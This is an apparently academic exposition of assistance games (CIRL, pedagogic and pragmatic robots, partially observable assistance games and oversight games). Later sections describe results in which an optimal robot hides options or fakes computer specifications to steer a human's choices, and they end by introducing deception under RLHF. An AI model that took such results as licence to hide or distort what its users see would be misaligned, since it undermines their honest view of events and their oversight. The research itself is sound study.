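When the human moves only once, whether the state and θ are enough depends on when she moves. In the last version of the screen game, her only move comes after the screen has gone blank, when the state no longer shows which two objects were possible. The state and θ are still enough for a single later move if the starting state carries no information about θ, because the robot's belief then stays at the prior until she acts.

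If the state contains the history, a policy that depends on s and θ is also a history-based policy. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) makes a similar point about its own model, in which using all past human actions is equivalent to using only the latest one if the state keeps the history. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a future assistance game for chatbots in which the state consists of all previous messages. Their claim about optimal policies would be correct for that game.

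Including the history in the state makes the set of states much larger, because every possible history needs a separate value. Recording the robot's belief instead can be more compact, but how the belief changes is defined only once the players have agreed on their policies.

**If the robot already knows θ**, its belief gives probability 1 to the true θ, which the human also knows. Lazarski and Fisac describe the two players as a "hive mind" that solves a single MDP, in which each action is a pair of one human action and one robot action. An MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on its state, so for each θ there is a best pair of actions in each state s. If several pairs are equally good, the players still have to choose the same one.

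**The state shows what the robot has learned about the person's goal.** In the kitchen game, suppose the robot starts by preparing bread, while the person prepares bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup. After one round, the counter has either two units of bread or one of bread and one of tomatoes, so anyone who looks at it can tell what the robot now believes. The person and the robot can then finish either meal in the second round. No pair of policies is faster, because a sandwich takes three units of ingredients and they can prepare at most two per round.

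Her policy in this example depends only on the counter and the recipe, but it still helps the robot infer which recipe she wants. A literal human who wanted soup might have started with meat, which both recipes need. Hadfield-Menell points out that some choices by such a human can leave the robot unsure of the recipe and delay the meal to a third round. A policy that depends only on the state and the reward parameter can therefore include teaching, but it can't adapt that teaching to anything the robot has learned that the state does not show.

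The restriction also loses nothing when the robot's policy ignores the history, because the robot's belief may change but its actions do not depend on that belief. If the robot chooses its action from the current state alone, then for each θ the person faces an ordinary MDP with states s, so one of her best responses depends only on s and θ. The same is true in a game where she moves first and the robot also reacts to the action she has just taken.

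This result covers only her best response to that robot. The two policies often will not form an optimal pair, because a robot that ignores the history cannot combine evidence from different rounds. In the four-object game, such a robot would have to fetch without using her earlier presses, so it would be right a quarter of the time.

When a robot learns from a human's actions through inverse reinforcement learning, her best-response problem changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it with a state that includes the world state, the reward parameters and the robot's belief.

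### What the restriction buys

Fixing a state-and-parameter policy for the human turns the game into a problem with one decision-maker. Malik and colleagues write out the probabilities. In state s, with reward parameter θ, if the robot takes action aᴿ, the probability that the human takes action aᴴ and the next state is s′ is

P(s′, aᴴ | s, θ, aᴿ) = π(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)

and θ stays the same. Neither factor refers to the robot's belief or to what it plans to do later. The robot therefore faces a POMDP with hidden state (s, θ), in which it observes her actions and the world state. This is the assistance POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that finding a best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a problem of this kind.

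The robot then has to choose only its own action and does not need to work out a policy for the human. In the kitchen, it has four options however many recipes there are, while each extra recipe multiplies the coordinator's options by four. Planning can still be very hard, but the robot can use any method for solving POMDPs.

Most of this simplification comes from fixing the human policy in advance. Having the policy depend only on s and θ mainly keeps the state small. If the fixed policy also depended on the last pair of actions, a planner could add those actions to the state. A kitchen with 100 counter states and two recipes would then have up to 3,200 combined states instead of 200. With enough memory, the planner could add the whole history. The robot has seen that history too, so it would still be uncertain only about θ, but its best action could depend on the history as well as on the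 counter and its belief about θ.

Hadfield-Menell explains that the restriction leaves out how the robot's actions can influence a human who responds to the history, even when those actions leave the world state unchanged. For example, a robot that waits after an ambiguous signal might prompt a clearer one. A robot that assumes the human's policy depends only on the state and the reward parameter assigns no such benefit to waiting, because it expects her next action to come from the same distribution as before.

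The planner's set of actions can be small even when the human responds to the robot. The algorithm of Malik and colleagues recomputes her response to each of the robot's plans, and it still lets the planner choose among the robot's actions alone.

Restricting the human's policy to depend only on the state and reward parameter can even make planning harder if the planner also has to find the best human policy. The coordinator can choose a separate decision rule for each belief, but a human restricted in this way has to use the same rule every time she reaches a state, whatever the robot believes. The planner therefore cannot optimise the rule for one belief without affecting the others. With 100 counter states, two recipes and four actions, there are 4²⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, deterministic policies. Checking each one would also require solving the assistance POMDP it creates.

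An optimal solution to an assistance POMDP is only a best response to the human policy it assumes. If the person in the four-object game always presses the same button for a given object, the robot cannot earn more than 1/2, however well it plans. Hadfield-Menell calls the human policy "a highly influential component of the environment" and says the model in which the person's behaviour depends only on the state and θ is useful but "wrong in potentially meaningful ways".

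### Optimal, realistic or convenient

A researcher who writes the human policy as π(a | s, θ) could be claiming that some optimal human policy has this form, that people behave this way, or that the assumption makes the problem easier to solve. Each claim needs a different kind of support. The two games show that the first claim is false in general, although it holds for many particular games. The third is true when the human policy is fixed in advance.

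Laidlaw and colleagues do not need the first claim for their training method, because a best response to a fixed human model is worth finding whether or not the model is part of an optimal pair. The mistaken citation does not undermine their results with real users. The mistake would matter more to someone who searched only for pairs in which the human's policy depends on just the state and the reward parameter, and who believed that the best of these pairs was optimal for the whole game. In the game with the clock, that search would get no higher than 8/9.

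Whether people behave this way is an empirical question that theorems about optimal policies can't settle. People may forget useful things or remember things that an optimal partner would ignore. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a model given the history predicted their players' actions better than one given only the current state.

A robot that wrongly assumes a person's actions depend only on the state and the reward parameter can do worse with someone who communicates well than with someone who fits the assumption. Suppose the robot in the four-object game may fetch only at the third step. It assumes that, at each step, the person presses red with probability 0.9 if she wants object 1 or 2, and with probability 0.1 if she wants object 3 or 4. If she does behave this way, the robot is right 45 per cent of the time. If she uses the two-press code instead, she presses the same colour twice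 when she wants object 1 or 4, and the robot identifies the right pair of objects and then guesses between them. When she wants object 2 or 3, she presses one button of each colour. The robot treats the two presses as conflicting evidence, returns to its prior, and is right a quarter of the time. Its overall success rate with the code is 37.5 per cent, whereas a robot that knew the code would always be right.

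## Why the best human policy teaches

A person who knows what the robot believes can choose actions to change that belief. A literal human never does this on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that being literal can reduce her reward, even when the robot expects her to be literal and responds as well as it can. Their proof is a single example small enough to work through by hand.

### Paperclips and staples

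A person and a robot make office supplies. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1, and the robot initially considers all values of θ equally likely. She acts first and makes two items: two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot sees what she made and then acts once without her. It can make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. The reward for p paperclips and q staples is

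R = θp + (1 − θ)q

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an apprenticeship game. It has a learning phase, in which the robot can learn from the human, and a deployment phase, in which the robot works alone.

A literal human considers only the two items she makes herself. She makes two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 1/2, two staples, two paperclips, or one of each would all earn her 1, and in the proof she makes one of each.

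Because the robot gets no further evidence about θ in the deployment phase, it should act as if θ were equal to the mean of its belief (Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper). This works because the reward is linear in θ, so averaging the reward over the belief gives the same result as computing the reward at the mean θ. If the reward were not linear in θ, the robot would have to average the rewards themselves.

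If the human makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/2, with a mean of 1/4. It then expects a reward of 67.5 from making 90 staples, 50 from making 50 of each and 22.5 from making 90 paperclips, so it makes 90 staples. If she makes two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. If she makes one of each, it concludes that θ is 1/2 and makes 50 of each, which earns 50, while 90 of either item would earn 45.

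In the last case, the robot could respond in any way without lowering its expected reward, because a literal human makes one of each only when θ is exactly 1/2, which has probability zero under a uniform prior. The proof uses the natural response. A robot that allowed for occasional mistakes by the human would respond in the same way, provided she was equally prone to them in both directions, because its mean estimate of θ would still be 1/2.

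**The human's best response to that robot.** She can now predict what the robot will do, so she is really choosing among three totals:

| She makes | The robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making two staples and making one of each are equally good when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, making one of each and making two paperclips are equally good at θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Her best response is therefore to make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

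If a person with θ = 0.49 makes two staples, she earns 1.02 herself and the robot's 90 staples add 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, she earns 1 and the robot adds 50, for a total of 51. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains about 4.1 overall.

The average gain is much smaller. With a literal human, the total is 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ, which averages 3/4, so the expected total is 69. Teaching changes nothing outside the interval from 41/92 to 51/92. Inside it, the gain rises from 0 at the edges to 5 in the middle and averages 2.5. The interval has width 10/92, so the expected total becomes

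69 + 2.5 · 10/92 ≈ 69.27

A robot that learned nothing from her would always make 50 of each, for an average total of 51.5, and one that knew θ from the start would raise the average to about 69.28. So most of the benefit in this game comes from the robot watching her, even if she is literal, and teaching adds nearly all of the small remainder.

She can also teach too much by making one of each for too many values of θ. To illustrate Theorem 2, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a human who makes one of each whenever θ lies between 1/3 and 2/3. The robot responds to each of her actions as before, but the expected total falls to about 68.1, less than the literal human gets. At θ = 0.35, for example, 90 staples would be much better than 50 of each.

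### What Theorem 3 does and does not show

The example proves Theorem 3, that there are apprenticeship games in which

br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ

where πᴱ is the literal policy and br(π) is the best response to π. If the robot responds as well as possible to a literal human, she may do better by ceasing to be literal. A robot that uses IRL can therefore give its user a reason to break the assumption it relies on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly. This is a prediction about people, and it presupposes that they know how the robot will respond.

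The theorem does not imply that a literal human does worse in every game. If the robot could make only 90 staples or 90 paperclips, making one of each would never help, and the literal policy would be a best response. The benefit of teaching also varies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found clearer benefits in simulated grid navigation.

The theorem also does not imply that the robot should stop assuming a literal human. In the office-supply game, if the robot learns that the human is teaching and she makes two staples, its mean for θ is about 0.22 instead of 0.25, but it still makes 90 staples. Its responses to her other two choices do not change either, so a robot designed for a literal human is already the best partner for this teacher.

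A literal policy can also be a best response to the robot and still not belong to an optimal pair. Hadfield-Menell proved this in the 2021 dissertation with another apprenticeship game. A person demonstrates a route through terrain without lava, and the robot later chooses between working in a place with lava and one without. She is equally likely to like or dislike lava, and several routes are equally good for her in the demonstration. If she picks among them at random, the robot learns nothing about her preference and has to guess. Because the robot ignores which of these routes she takes, she gains nothing by choosing more carefully. But if the two had agreed that one route means "choose lava" and another means "avoid it", the robot would always choose correctly, and her demonstration would be just as good for her.

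As with the red and blue buttons, neither player can escape the worse outcome alone, and the opposite agreement would work just as well.

### Teaching as a way to earn reward

A CIRL game has no separate reward for informing the robot. Fisac and colleagues adapted a psychological model of teaching in which the teacher tries to make the learner believe the right hypothesis. In their version, the human cares only about how well the team does at the task, so she teaches to the extent that a better-informed robot will earn more reward.

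Her values therefore have to include what the robot will do after it has interpreted her action. If aᴿ is the robot's action, which she sees before choosing her own action a, Fisac and colleagues write

π(a | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a, aᴿ; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ π(a | s, b, aᴿ; θ) · b(θ)

Q(s, b, a, aᴿ; θ) = R(s, a, aᴿ; θ) + γ · E[Q(s′, b′, a′, aᴿ′; θ)]

where primes mark the next round. The formulas depend on each other. Her policy depends on Q, Q depends on the robot's next belief b′, and b′ depends on the policy that the robot thinks she follows. A solution is a fixed point, a policy and a way of interpreting it that are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues call it a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium.

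The planner can work backwards from the end of the game. In the last round, the human can't influence any later robot action, so Q is just the immediate reward and she has no reason to teach. One round earlier, she may accept a lower immediate reward if the resulting belief leads the robot to a better final action. Each step back requires solving for another fixed point at every belief the robot might have.

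### From a literal human to a pragmatic robot

In some games, Lazarski and Fisac (July 2026) avoid searching for a fixed point. They start with a literal human and let each player respond in turn, stopping after the robot's second response. Their method builds on Lazarski's undergraduate thesis, *One Step to Alignment* (2026).

The human moves first. The four models below apply when one round is left. In longer games, the value of later rounds has to be added to the reward R.

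**The literal human** chooses by the value Q₀ of working alone:

π₀(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(βᴴ · Q₀(s, a; θ))

**The literal robot** assumes that she follows π₀. It updates its belief and then tends to choose the response with the highest expected reward:

b₁(θ | a) ∝ π₀(a | s, θ) · b(θ)

π₁(aᴿ | s, b, a) ∝ exp(βᴿ · Σ_θ b₁(θ | a) · R(s, a, aᴿ; θ))

**The pedagogic human** averages over the literal robot's responses:

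Q₂(s, b, a; θ) = Σ_aᴿ π₁(aᴿ | s, b, a) · R(s, a, aᴿ; θ)

π₂(a | s, b, θ) ∝ exp(βᴴ · Q₂(s, b, a; θ))

**The pragmatic robot** assumes that she follows π₂:

b₃(θ | a) ∝ π₂(a | s, b, θ) · b(θ)

It then chooses the response with the highest expected reward under b₃. βᴴ and βᴿ are the rationality parameters of the human and the literal robot.

The office-supply example goes no further than the pedagogic human, because the literal robot already responds correctly to her. But in the block-building game that Lazarski and Fisac use, the literal robot can make the right outcome impossible.

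### A ceiling on what a literal robot can infer

The person and the robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are in place, and each player adds one more, the person first. Each new block goes on the side or on top. Shape A needs both new blocks on the side, and shape B needs one on the side and one on top. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1:

| Her block, robot's block | Reward for shape A | Reward for shape B |
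|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Let b be the robot's initial probability that she wants shape A. A perfectly rational literal human who wants A always puts her block on the side. If she wants B, she has two equally good places and chooses each half the time. When the robot sees a block on the side, Bayes' rule gives the probability of A as

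b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b)

The robot should put its block on the side only if this probability is above 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3. Suppose b is 0.2 and she wants shape A. If she puts her block on the side, the robot's probability of A rises only to 1/3. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot is certain that she wants B and puts its block on the side. They build shape B in both cases.

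Being more rational does not help her. A person who wants B chooses the side half the time whatever βᴴ is, because both places are equally good. A block on the side is therefore at most twice as likely under A as under B, so 2b/(1 + b) is an upper limit for every value of βᴴ. Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling.

The same calculation works for any two goals that share a literally optimal action. If the action is one of k equally good actions for the true goal and one of m for the other goal, the literal robot's probability of the true goal approaches

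m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b))

as the human becomes perfectly rational, where b is now the prior probability of the true goal. If k and m are equal, the probability stays at b and the robot learns nothing. The ceiling applies to a single observation. In a longer game, further actions might still correct the robot, but here she has only one block to place.

### How the pragmatic robot breaks the tie

A pedagogic human who wants shape B has a reason to prefer one of her two good places. Suppose again that b = 0.2, and that the literal robot she imagines chooses with βᴿ = 1. Lazarski and Fisac calculate its beliefs for a perfectly rational human, and their formulas then give these values:

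| Her block | Chance that the literal robot puts its block on the side | Her expected reward if she wants A | Her expected reward if she wants B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 34% | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | 88% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

The human should put her block on the side if she wants A and on top if she wants B. A pragmatic robot that knows this can tell from that one block which shape she wants, so the team earns 2 either way. The same actions are best for every b strictly between 0 and 1, so her policy needs only the state and θ.

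This result depends on the noise in the imagined literal robot. If that robot always took its best response, then with b below 1/3 it would put its block on top after a side block and on the side after a top block. The person would end up with shape B whatever she did, so both actions would have the same value to her under either goal, and the pragmatic robot could learn nothing from her choice. With some noise, the literal robot is less sure of its move after a side block than after a top block, and makes the wrong move more often. This gives a person who wants B a slight reason to choose the top, and a perfectly rational person acts on any difference in value.

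Real people may not teach. In the example above, with b = 0.2 and βᴿ = 1, the pragmatic robot's belief in A after a side block passes 50 per cent once βᴴ exceeds about 2.7. If the imagined robot is more reliable, with βᴿ = 5, βᴴ must reach about 20. Lazarski and Fisac show that when b is below 1/3, the required βᴴ grows exponentially with βᴿ.

A strong prior against her goal makes it even harder for the robot to infer. Lazarski and Fisac plot the case b = 0.01, where a literal robot's belief in A can never exceed 2 per cent, however rational she is. A pragmatic robot's belief approaches 100 per cent as βᴴ increases, but with βᴿ = 1 it passes 50 per cent only at a βᴴ of about 270. At βᴴ = 5 it is still below 2 per cent, so for a moderately noisy person the two robots may be equally useless.

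### Games that one round of best responses solves

In general, the pedagogic human and the pragmatic robot are not an optimal pair. She plans for a literal robot and actually faces a pragmatic one. Lazarski and Fisac identify a class of games, which they call action-separable, in which this mismatch does no harm. A game belongs to the class at a given state and belief if it meets two conditions as βᴴ and βᴿ grow without limit:

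1. Every goal has its own pedagogically best actions, and no such action is also best for another goal.
2. These actions cost nothing. After any of them, the team can still earn as much as it would have earned from that state if the robot had known the goal all along.

One round of best responses is then optimal. No two goals share a best action, so the pragmatic robot learns the goal from the human's first move. That move loses no reward, so the two can still get as much as a fully informed team would have. No pair of policies can do better than that, so theirs is optimal.

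The block game meets both conditions. A person who wants shape A needs a block on the side anyway, and one who wants B eventually needs a block on top. The pragmatic robot and the pedagogic human earn 2 for either shape, the most any team could earn.

An algorithm can check the conditions by computing the pedagogic values and looking for actions that two goals share or that lose reward. If the values for a fully informed team are already known, its running time is proportional to |Θ| · |Aᴴ| · |Aᴿ|. With ten goals and four actions per player, this product is 160, whereas the coordinator in the POMDP reduction has about 4.2 million actions. However, a game with these numbers always fails the check, because at least two of the ten goals must share one of the human's four actions.

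The check fails because every goal needs at least one action of its own, so four actions can separate at most four goals. It also fails for the game with four objects and two buttons, although a two-press code solves that game perfectly. Lazarski and Fisac leave to future work the games in which one action is best for several goals and the robot has to narrow down the goals over several rounds.

The office-supply game does not meet the condition that teaching lose no reward. When θ is 0.49, the person gives up 0.02 in reward by making one of each item, so she and the robot earn slightly less than they would if the robot already knew θ.

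The method fails even in the simplest signalling game, which has one red button, one blue button and one object of each colour. A literal human is indifferent between the buttons, so the literal robot learns nothing from the human's choice. A pedagogic human who expects this is indifferent too, so the pragmatic robot has nothing to interpret. The method lets the players develop a convention from the literal human's habits, so it cannot produce one when those habits favour none. Lazarski and Fisac compare the resulting convention to a focal point, a solution people settle on because it stands out.

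The proof also assumes that the human knows her goal and the robot's belief, works out how a slightly noisy literal robot would respond to each action, and chooses the best action without error. The robot has to know that she reasons this way. A person who reasons one step more or one step less may send a different signal.

### Control when the model is wrong

Lazarski and Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot leaves the human more control than a literal one, even if its model of her is inaccurate. In the block game, for example, when b is below 1/3, the literal robot always completes shape B. The pragmatic robot always puts its block on the side, so the human gets A by placing hers on the side and B by placing it on top, whether or not she reasons about the robot. If she gets the wrong shape once, she can act differently next time, but with the literal robot no other action would change the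 shape.

Control of this kind does not guarantee a higher reward for someone who keeps behaving literally. With b = 0.2 and players who make no mistakes, the expected rewards are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.6 | 2 |

The pragmatic robot does worse when a literal human wants shape B. Either place would do for her, so half the time she puts her block on the side, and the robot takes this as a request for shape A. Milli and Dragan make a similar case for literal robots, arguing that these robots cope better when their model of the human is wrong. Which robot is better in the block game depends on how often people teach and on how quickly the others notice that where they put the block now matters.

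## Optimal human behaviour when the state is only partly visible

A pedagogic human predicts what the robot will infer from each of her actions. She can do so because both players see the whole state and each other's actions. In practice, a person who asks an assistant to install software sees little of what happens on the machine, and the assistant may not know what she has seen elsewhere.

### A game in which each player sees something different

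Emmons and colleagues study this situation as a partially observable assistance game (POAG). In each round, the human and the robot receive separate observations:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, {Ωᴴ, Ωᴿ}, O, P₀, γ⟩

Ωᴴ and Ωᴿ are the sets of observations that the human and the robot can receive. O(oᴴ, oᴿ | s′, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability of each pair of observations, given the new state and both actions. Everything else is as in a CIRL game, except that neither player automatically sees what the other did. The human policy has the form

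π(a | hᴴ, θ)

where hᴴ is the history of her own observations and actions.

In a CIRL game, the human can choose her actions using the robot's belief about θ in place of the history, because she has seen everything the robot has seen. Suppose instead that only she can see that the tomatoes in the kitchen have gone off. If she prepares bread, the robot cannot tell whether she wants a sandwich or wants soup but has rejected the tomatoes. Its new belief depends on how likely it thinks bad tomatoes are, which may depend on things that it has seen and she has not. She has to use her own history to estimate both that belief and the state of the world.

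The coordinator reduction has the same problem. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) explains that the coordinator's belief must cover both the state and every player's private memory. According to *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024), this belief reduces to an ordinary belief about the hidden state when only one side lacks information, as in CIRL. Finding an optimal pair of policies in a POAG is NEXP-hard in general, but if the players could share all their private information, the problem would reduce to a POMDP.

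In some games, the human can act optimally without using the full history. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), each player has one private fact that never changes. The human knows θ, and the robot knows ω, which determines how good its proposed action is. Everything else that either player learns is public, so they can keep a single shared belief about (θ, ω). The human uses the current situation, this shared belief, θ and the proposal to decide whether to trust or oversee the robot.

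### Hiding things from someone who plays optimally

Emmons and colleagues prove that a robot with the same reward as the human must sometimes hide information from her, even though free extra information never lowers the reward a person can expect when she decides alone.

A robot's action is observation-interfering if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if the human, without knowing the state, could produce the second by discarding or scrambling parts of the first.

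In one example, the human looks at a list of versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics processors (GPUs), and picks one to install. She earns 1 if the version is available and compatible with her other software, and 0 otherwise. The list shows which versions are available. Only the robot knows which are compatible, and it can only hide entries.

Emmons and colleagues use ten versions, but two are enough to show the effect. Each version may or may not be available and may or may not be compatible. Excluding the cases in which no version is both leaves seven equally likely combinations. In four of them, only one version is available, and it is compatible. In the other three, both are available, and a given version is compatible in two of the three. With the full list, she therefore succeeds 6/7 of the time. If the robot hides the incompatible versions, she can pick anything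 on the list and always succeed. With ten versions, she succeeds only about 53 per cent of the time when she sees the full list.

Every optimal policy pair in this game includes observation-interfering actions, because the robot has no other way to tell the human what it knows. In games where the robot observes nothing that the human doesn't, some optimal pair avoids such actions. The proof replaces each interfering action with its more informative alternative and has the human scramble the new observation herself, so that she acts as before. She can do this because the robot has no private information, so she knows when it would have interfered.

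With a communication channel, the robot also no longer needs to hide anything. It can show the full list and tell her which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues caution that this result assumes messages are free and that she reliably understands them, whereas real messages take time and people may misread them.

The incentive also disappears if interference is defined over the robot's whole policy. Hiding a version destroys information if the human does not know why it is missing. If she knows that the robot hides exactly the incompatible versions, she learns something from the shorter list that she would not have learned from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that every POAG has an optimal pair without interference in this sense. The robot still hides the same versions, but this no longer counts as interference. The policy-level definition can also be stricter. Under it,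 a robot that does not try a door because it knows the door is locked is interfering, since a visible attempt would have shown her that the door was locked.

### Taking observations at face value

The human in the CUDA game can treat the list as if it were unfiltered. Emmons and colleagues say that a human policy observes naively if it is a best response to some robot that never takes observation-interfering actions. If a thermometer reads 37 degrees, a person with such a policy acts as if that is the temperature, even if the robot could have set the reading to send her a message. The definition concerns behaviour, so the human in the CUDA game may know about the filter and still pick anything on the list.

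If the human knows the robot's policy, she can treat the robot as part of her environment and form correct probabilities about the state even when the robot hides information. Emmons and colleagues therefore call this interference rather than deception.

Taking the robot's behaviour at face value is harmless in some games. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), describe a robot that has written code to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the robot knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code earns:

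| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code earns 0. If the robot always asks first, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an expected reward of 1. In the best pair of policies, which earns 7/4, the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, but her best answers stay the same, so she loses nothing if she fails to notice.

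The same habit lowers the payoff in Tong's game. A warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf, which is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The robot can tell which is true from its sensors, but the operator knows only that the probability of a bad bracket is 0.3. She can stop the retrieval if the robot asks her, but asking lowers the payoff by 100.

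Suppose the operator does not treat the robot's question as evidence that the bracket is bad. The retrieval is then worth 0.7 · 430 − 0.3 · 840 = 49 to her on average, so she lets it go ahead, and the robot has no reason to ask even when it knows that the shelf will collapse. If both know that the robot asks only when the bracket is bad, she stops the retrieval when asked. In Tong's example, the robot thinks there is an even chance that the operator would never want to stop it, so the average gain from this shared understanding is 0.3 · (0.5 · 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal. An operator who ignores the meaning of the question wrongly allows the retrieval whenever she puts the probability of a bad bracket at or below about 34 per cent.

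Over repeated rounds, she can also learn from the results. A bad bracket causes a dropped item or a toppled stack 90 per cent of the time, and a sound one never does. She would probably find out about a bad bracket after one retrieval, but only through harm that a question could have prevented.

### Choices that reveal the wrong preference

Emmons and colleagues also define when a human acts naively. If her choice cannot affect how the world changes, she picks the option with the highest immediate reward, given some expectation of what the robot will do, and never gives up reward just to inform the robot. This assumption covers only such choices, whereas a literal human ignores the robot's learning in every choice.

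In the example, a person chooses between two computers in a cluster. Later, the robot chooses for her between a computer built around GPUs and one with only ordinary processors (CPUs). The robot's choice earns 10 if it matches her preference and 0 otherwise. She also has a weaker preference between Intel and AMD processors, worth 1 in her own choice. Suppose the two preferences are independent and equally likely to go either way, and that both computers offered to her are CPU machines, one from each brand.

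If the robot shows her the true specifications, she picks her favourite brand and earns 1. The robot learns nothing about her GPU preference from that choice, so it guesses and earns 5 on average, for a total of 6. If the robot instead makes one of the machines look as if it has a GPU, her choice reveals her GPU preference, which matters more than brand. She gets her favourite brand only half the time, but the robot always chooses correctly, and the total rises to 10.5.

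She could get the same total without hiding by choosing the first computer if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs. Emmons and colleagues find this implausible because it requires an agreed code that overrides her preference between the machines in front of her. They prove that in every optimal pair of this game, either the human does not act naively or the robot interferes.

The false specifications count as interference under both definitions, so judging the robot's whole policy does not help. Messages from the robot do not help either, because the human has the missing information. The robot's incentive to interfere disappears if she plays optimally and uses the code, or if she has a separate channel for telling the robot her preferences. With channels in both directions, every POAG has an optimal policy pair in which the human is naive and the robot never interferes. The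 robot could ask about GPUs, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants that make many decisions, where asking each time would be a burden.

Both kinds of naivety are assumptions about which policies people would plausibly follow. Emmons and colleagues based these assumptions on the idea that people rarely use consequential actions as a code. They did not test the assumptions with human subjects.

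### When more information causes more mistakes

If the human is Boltzmann-rational, she makes more mistakes when her options are close in value. This alone can give the robot a reason to hide information, even if neither player has private information.

Suppose she has to run a command with one of two flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The robot can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which flag is better. With the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4. At β = 1, her results are:

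| What she reads | Value of the better flag to her | Chance of a mistake | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.928 |
| Manual | 7 or 1 | 0.1% or 26.9% | 3.862 |

The manual makes the human slightly less likely to make a mistake when the choice matters a lot, and much more likely to make one when it matters little. Emmons and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but their model contains no reading errors, and the whole effect comes from the rule that links mistakes to differences in value.

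In this example, the summary is better than the manual only when β is above about 0.774. A less reliable person often makes mistakes even when the better flag is worth 7, and the manual prevents enough of those mistakes to be worth showing. As β grows further, mistakes become rare with either document and the summary's advantage shrinks towards zero, which it reaches when the human is perfectly rational.

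Emmons and colleagues prove that for every positive β there is a game where the robot should interfere with a Boltzmann-rational human's observations. This follows from the example, because multiplying all rewards by a factor affects her choices in the same way as multiplying β by that factor. The robot's action again counts as interference under both definitions. A communication channel would not help, because neither player has private information to share.

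### How much a robot should hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding an option has a downside. The human chooses one of five products. Each is worth Hᵢ + Rᵢ, where both parts are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. She sees only the H values, and the robot sees the R values of some of the products. The robot first hides a fixed number of products. She then chooses each remaining product with probability proportional to exp(βHᵢ), and infers nothing from which ones are hidden.

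The robot's best response is to hide the products with the lowest R values, counting each R it cannot see as 0.5. Emmons and colleagues estimated the rewards from 30,000 simulated games per setting. For a human who always picks the highest H she can see, the rules of the game give these exact averages:

| Products hidden | Robot sees no R values | Robot sees two | Robot sees five |
|---|---|---|---|
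| 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1.300 | 1.352 | 1.383 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 1.333 | 1.417 |
| 3 | 1.167 | 1.292 | 1.417 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.208 | 1.333 |

A robot with no private information should hide no products. A robot that sees two R values should hide one, and a robot that sees all five should hide two or three. Hiding more than this wastes the human's knowledge of the H values.

With two R values visible to the robot, Emmons and colleagues also varied β from 0.01 to 100. At 0.01, the human chooses almost at random, so the robot should hide four products, which leaves her no choice and raises the average reward from about 1 to about 1.21. This result depends heavily on the assumed human policy. If a designer underestimated β, the robot would take decisions away from someone who could have made them well.

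### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Emmons and colleagues assume that the robot maximises the human's true reward. Many AI systems instead learn from human judgements of their behaviour, most commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of behaviours, and the system learns a reward function that explains their choices, then a policy that maximises it.

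Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, ask what RLHF learns if people see only part of the behaviour they judge. The human in their model sees a sequence of observations o and forms a belief B(s | o) about the sequence of states s that produced it. If G(s) is the true total reward of a sequence, she prefers o to o′ with probability

σ(β · [E_B(G | o) − E_B(G | o′)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and E_B is the average under her belief. This is a Boltzmann-rational choice between what she thinks happened in each case.

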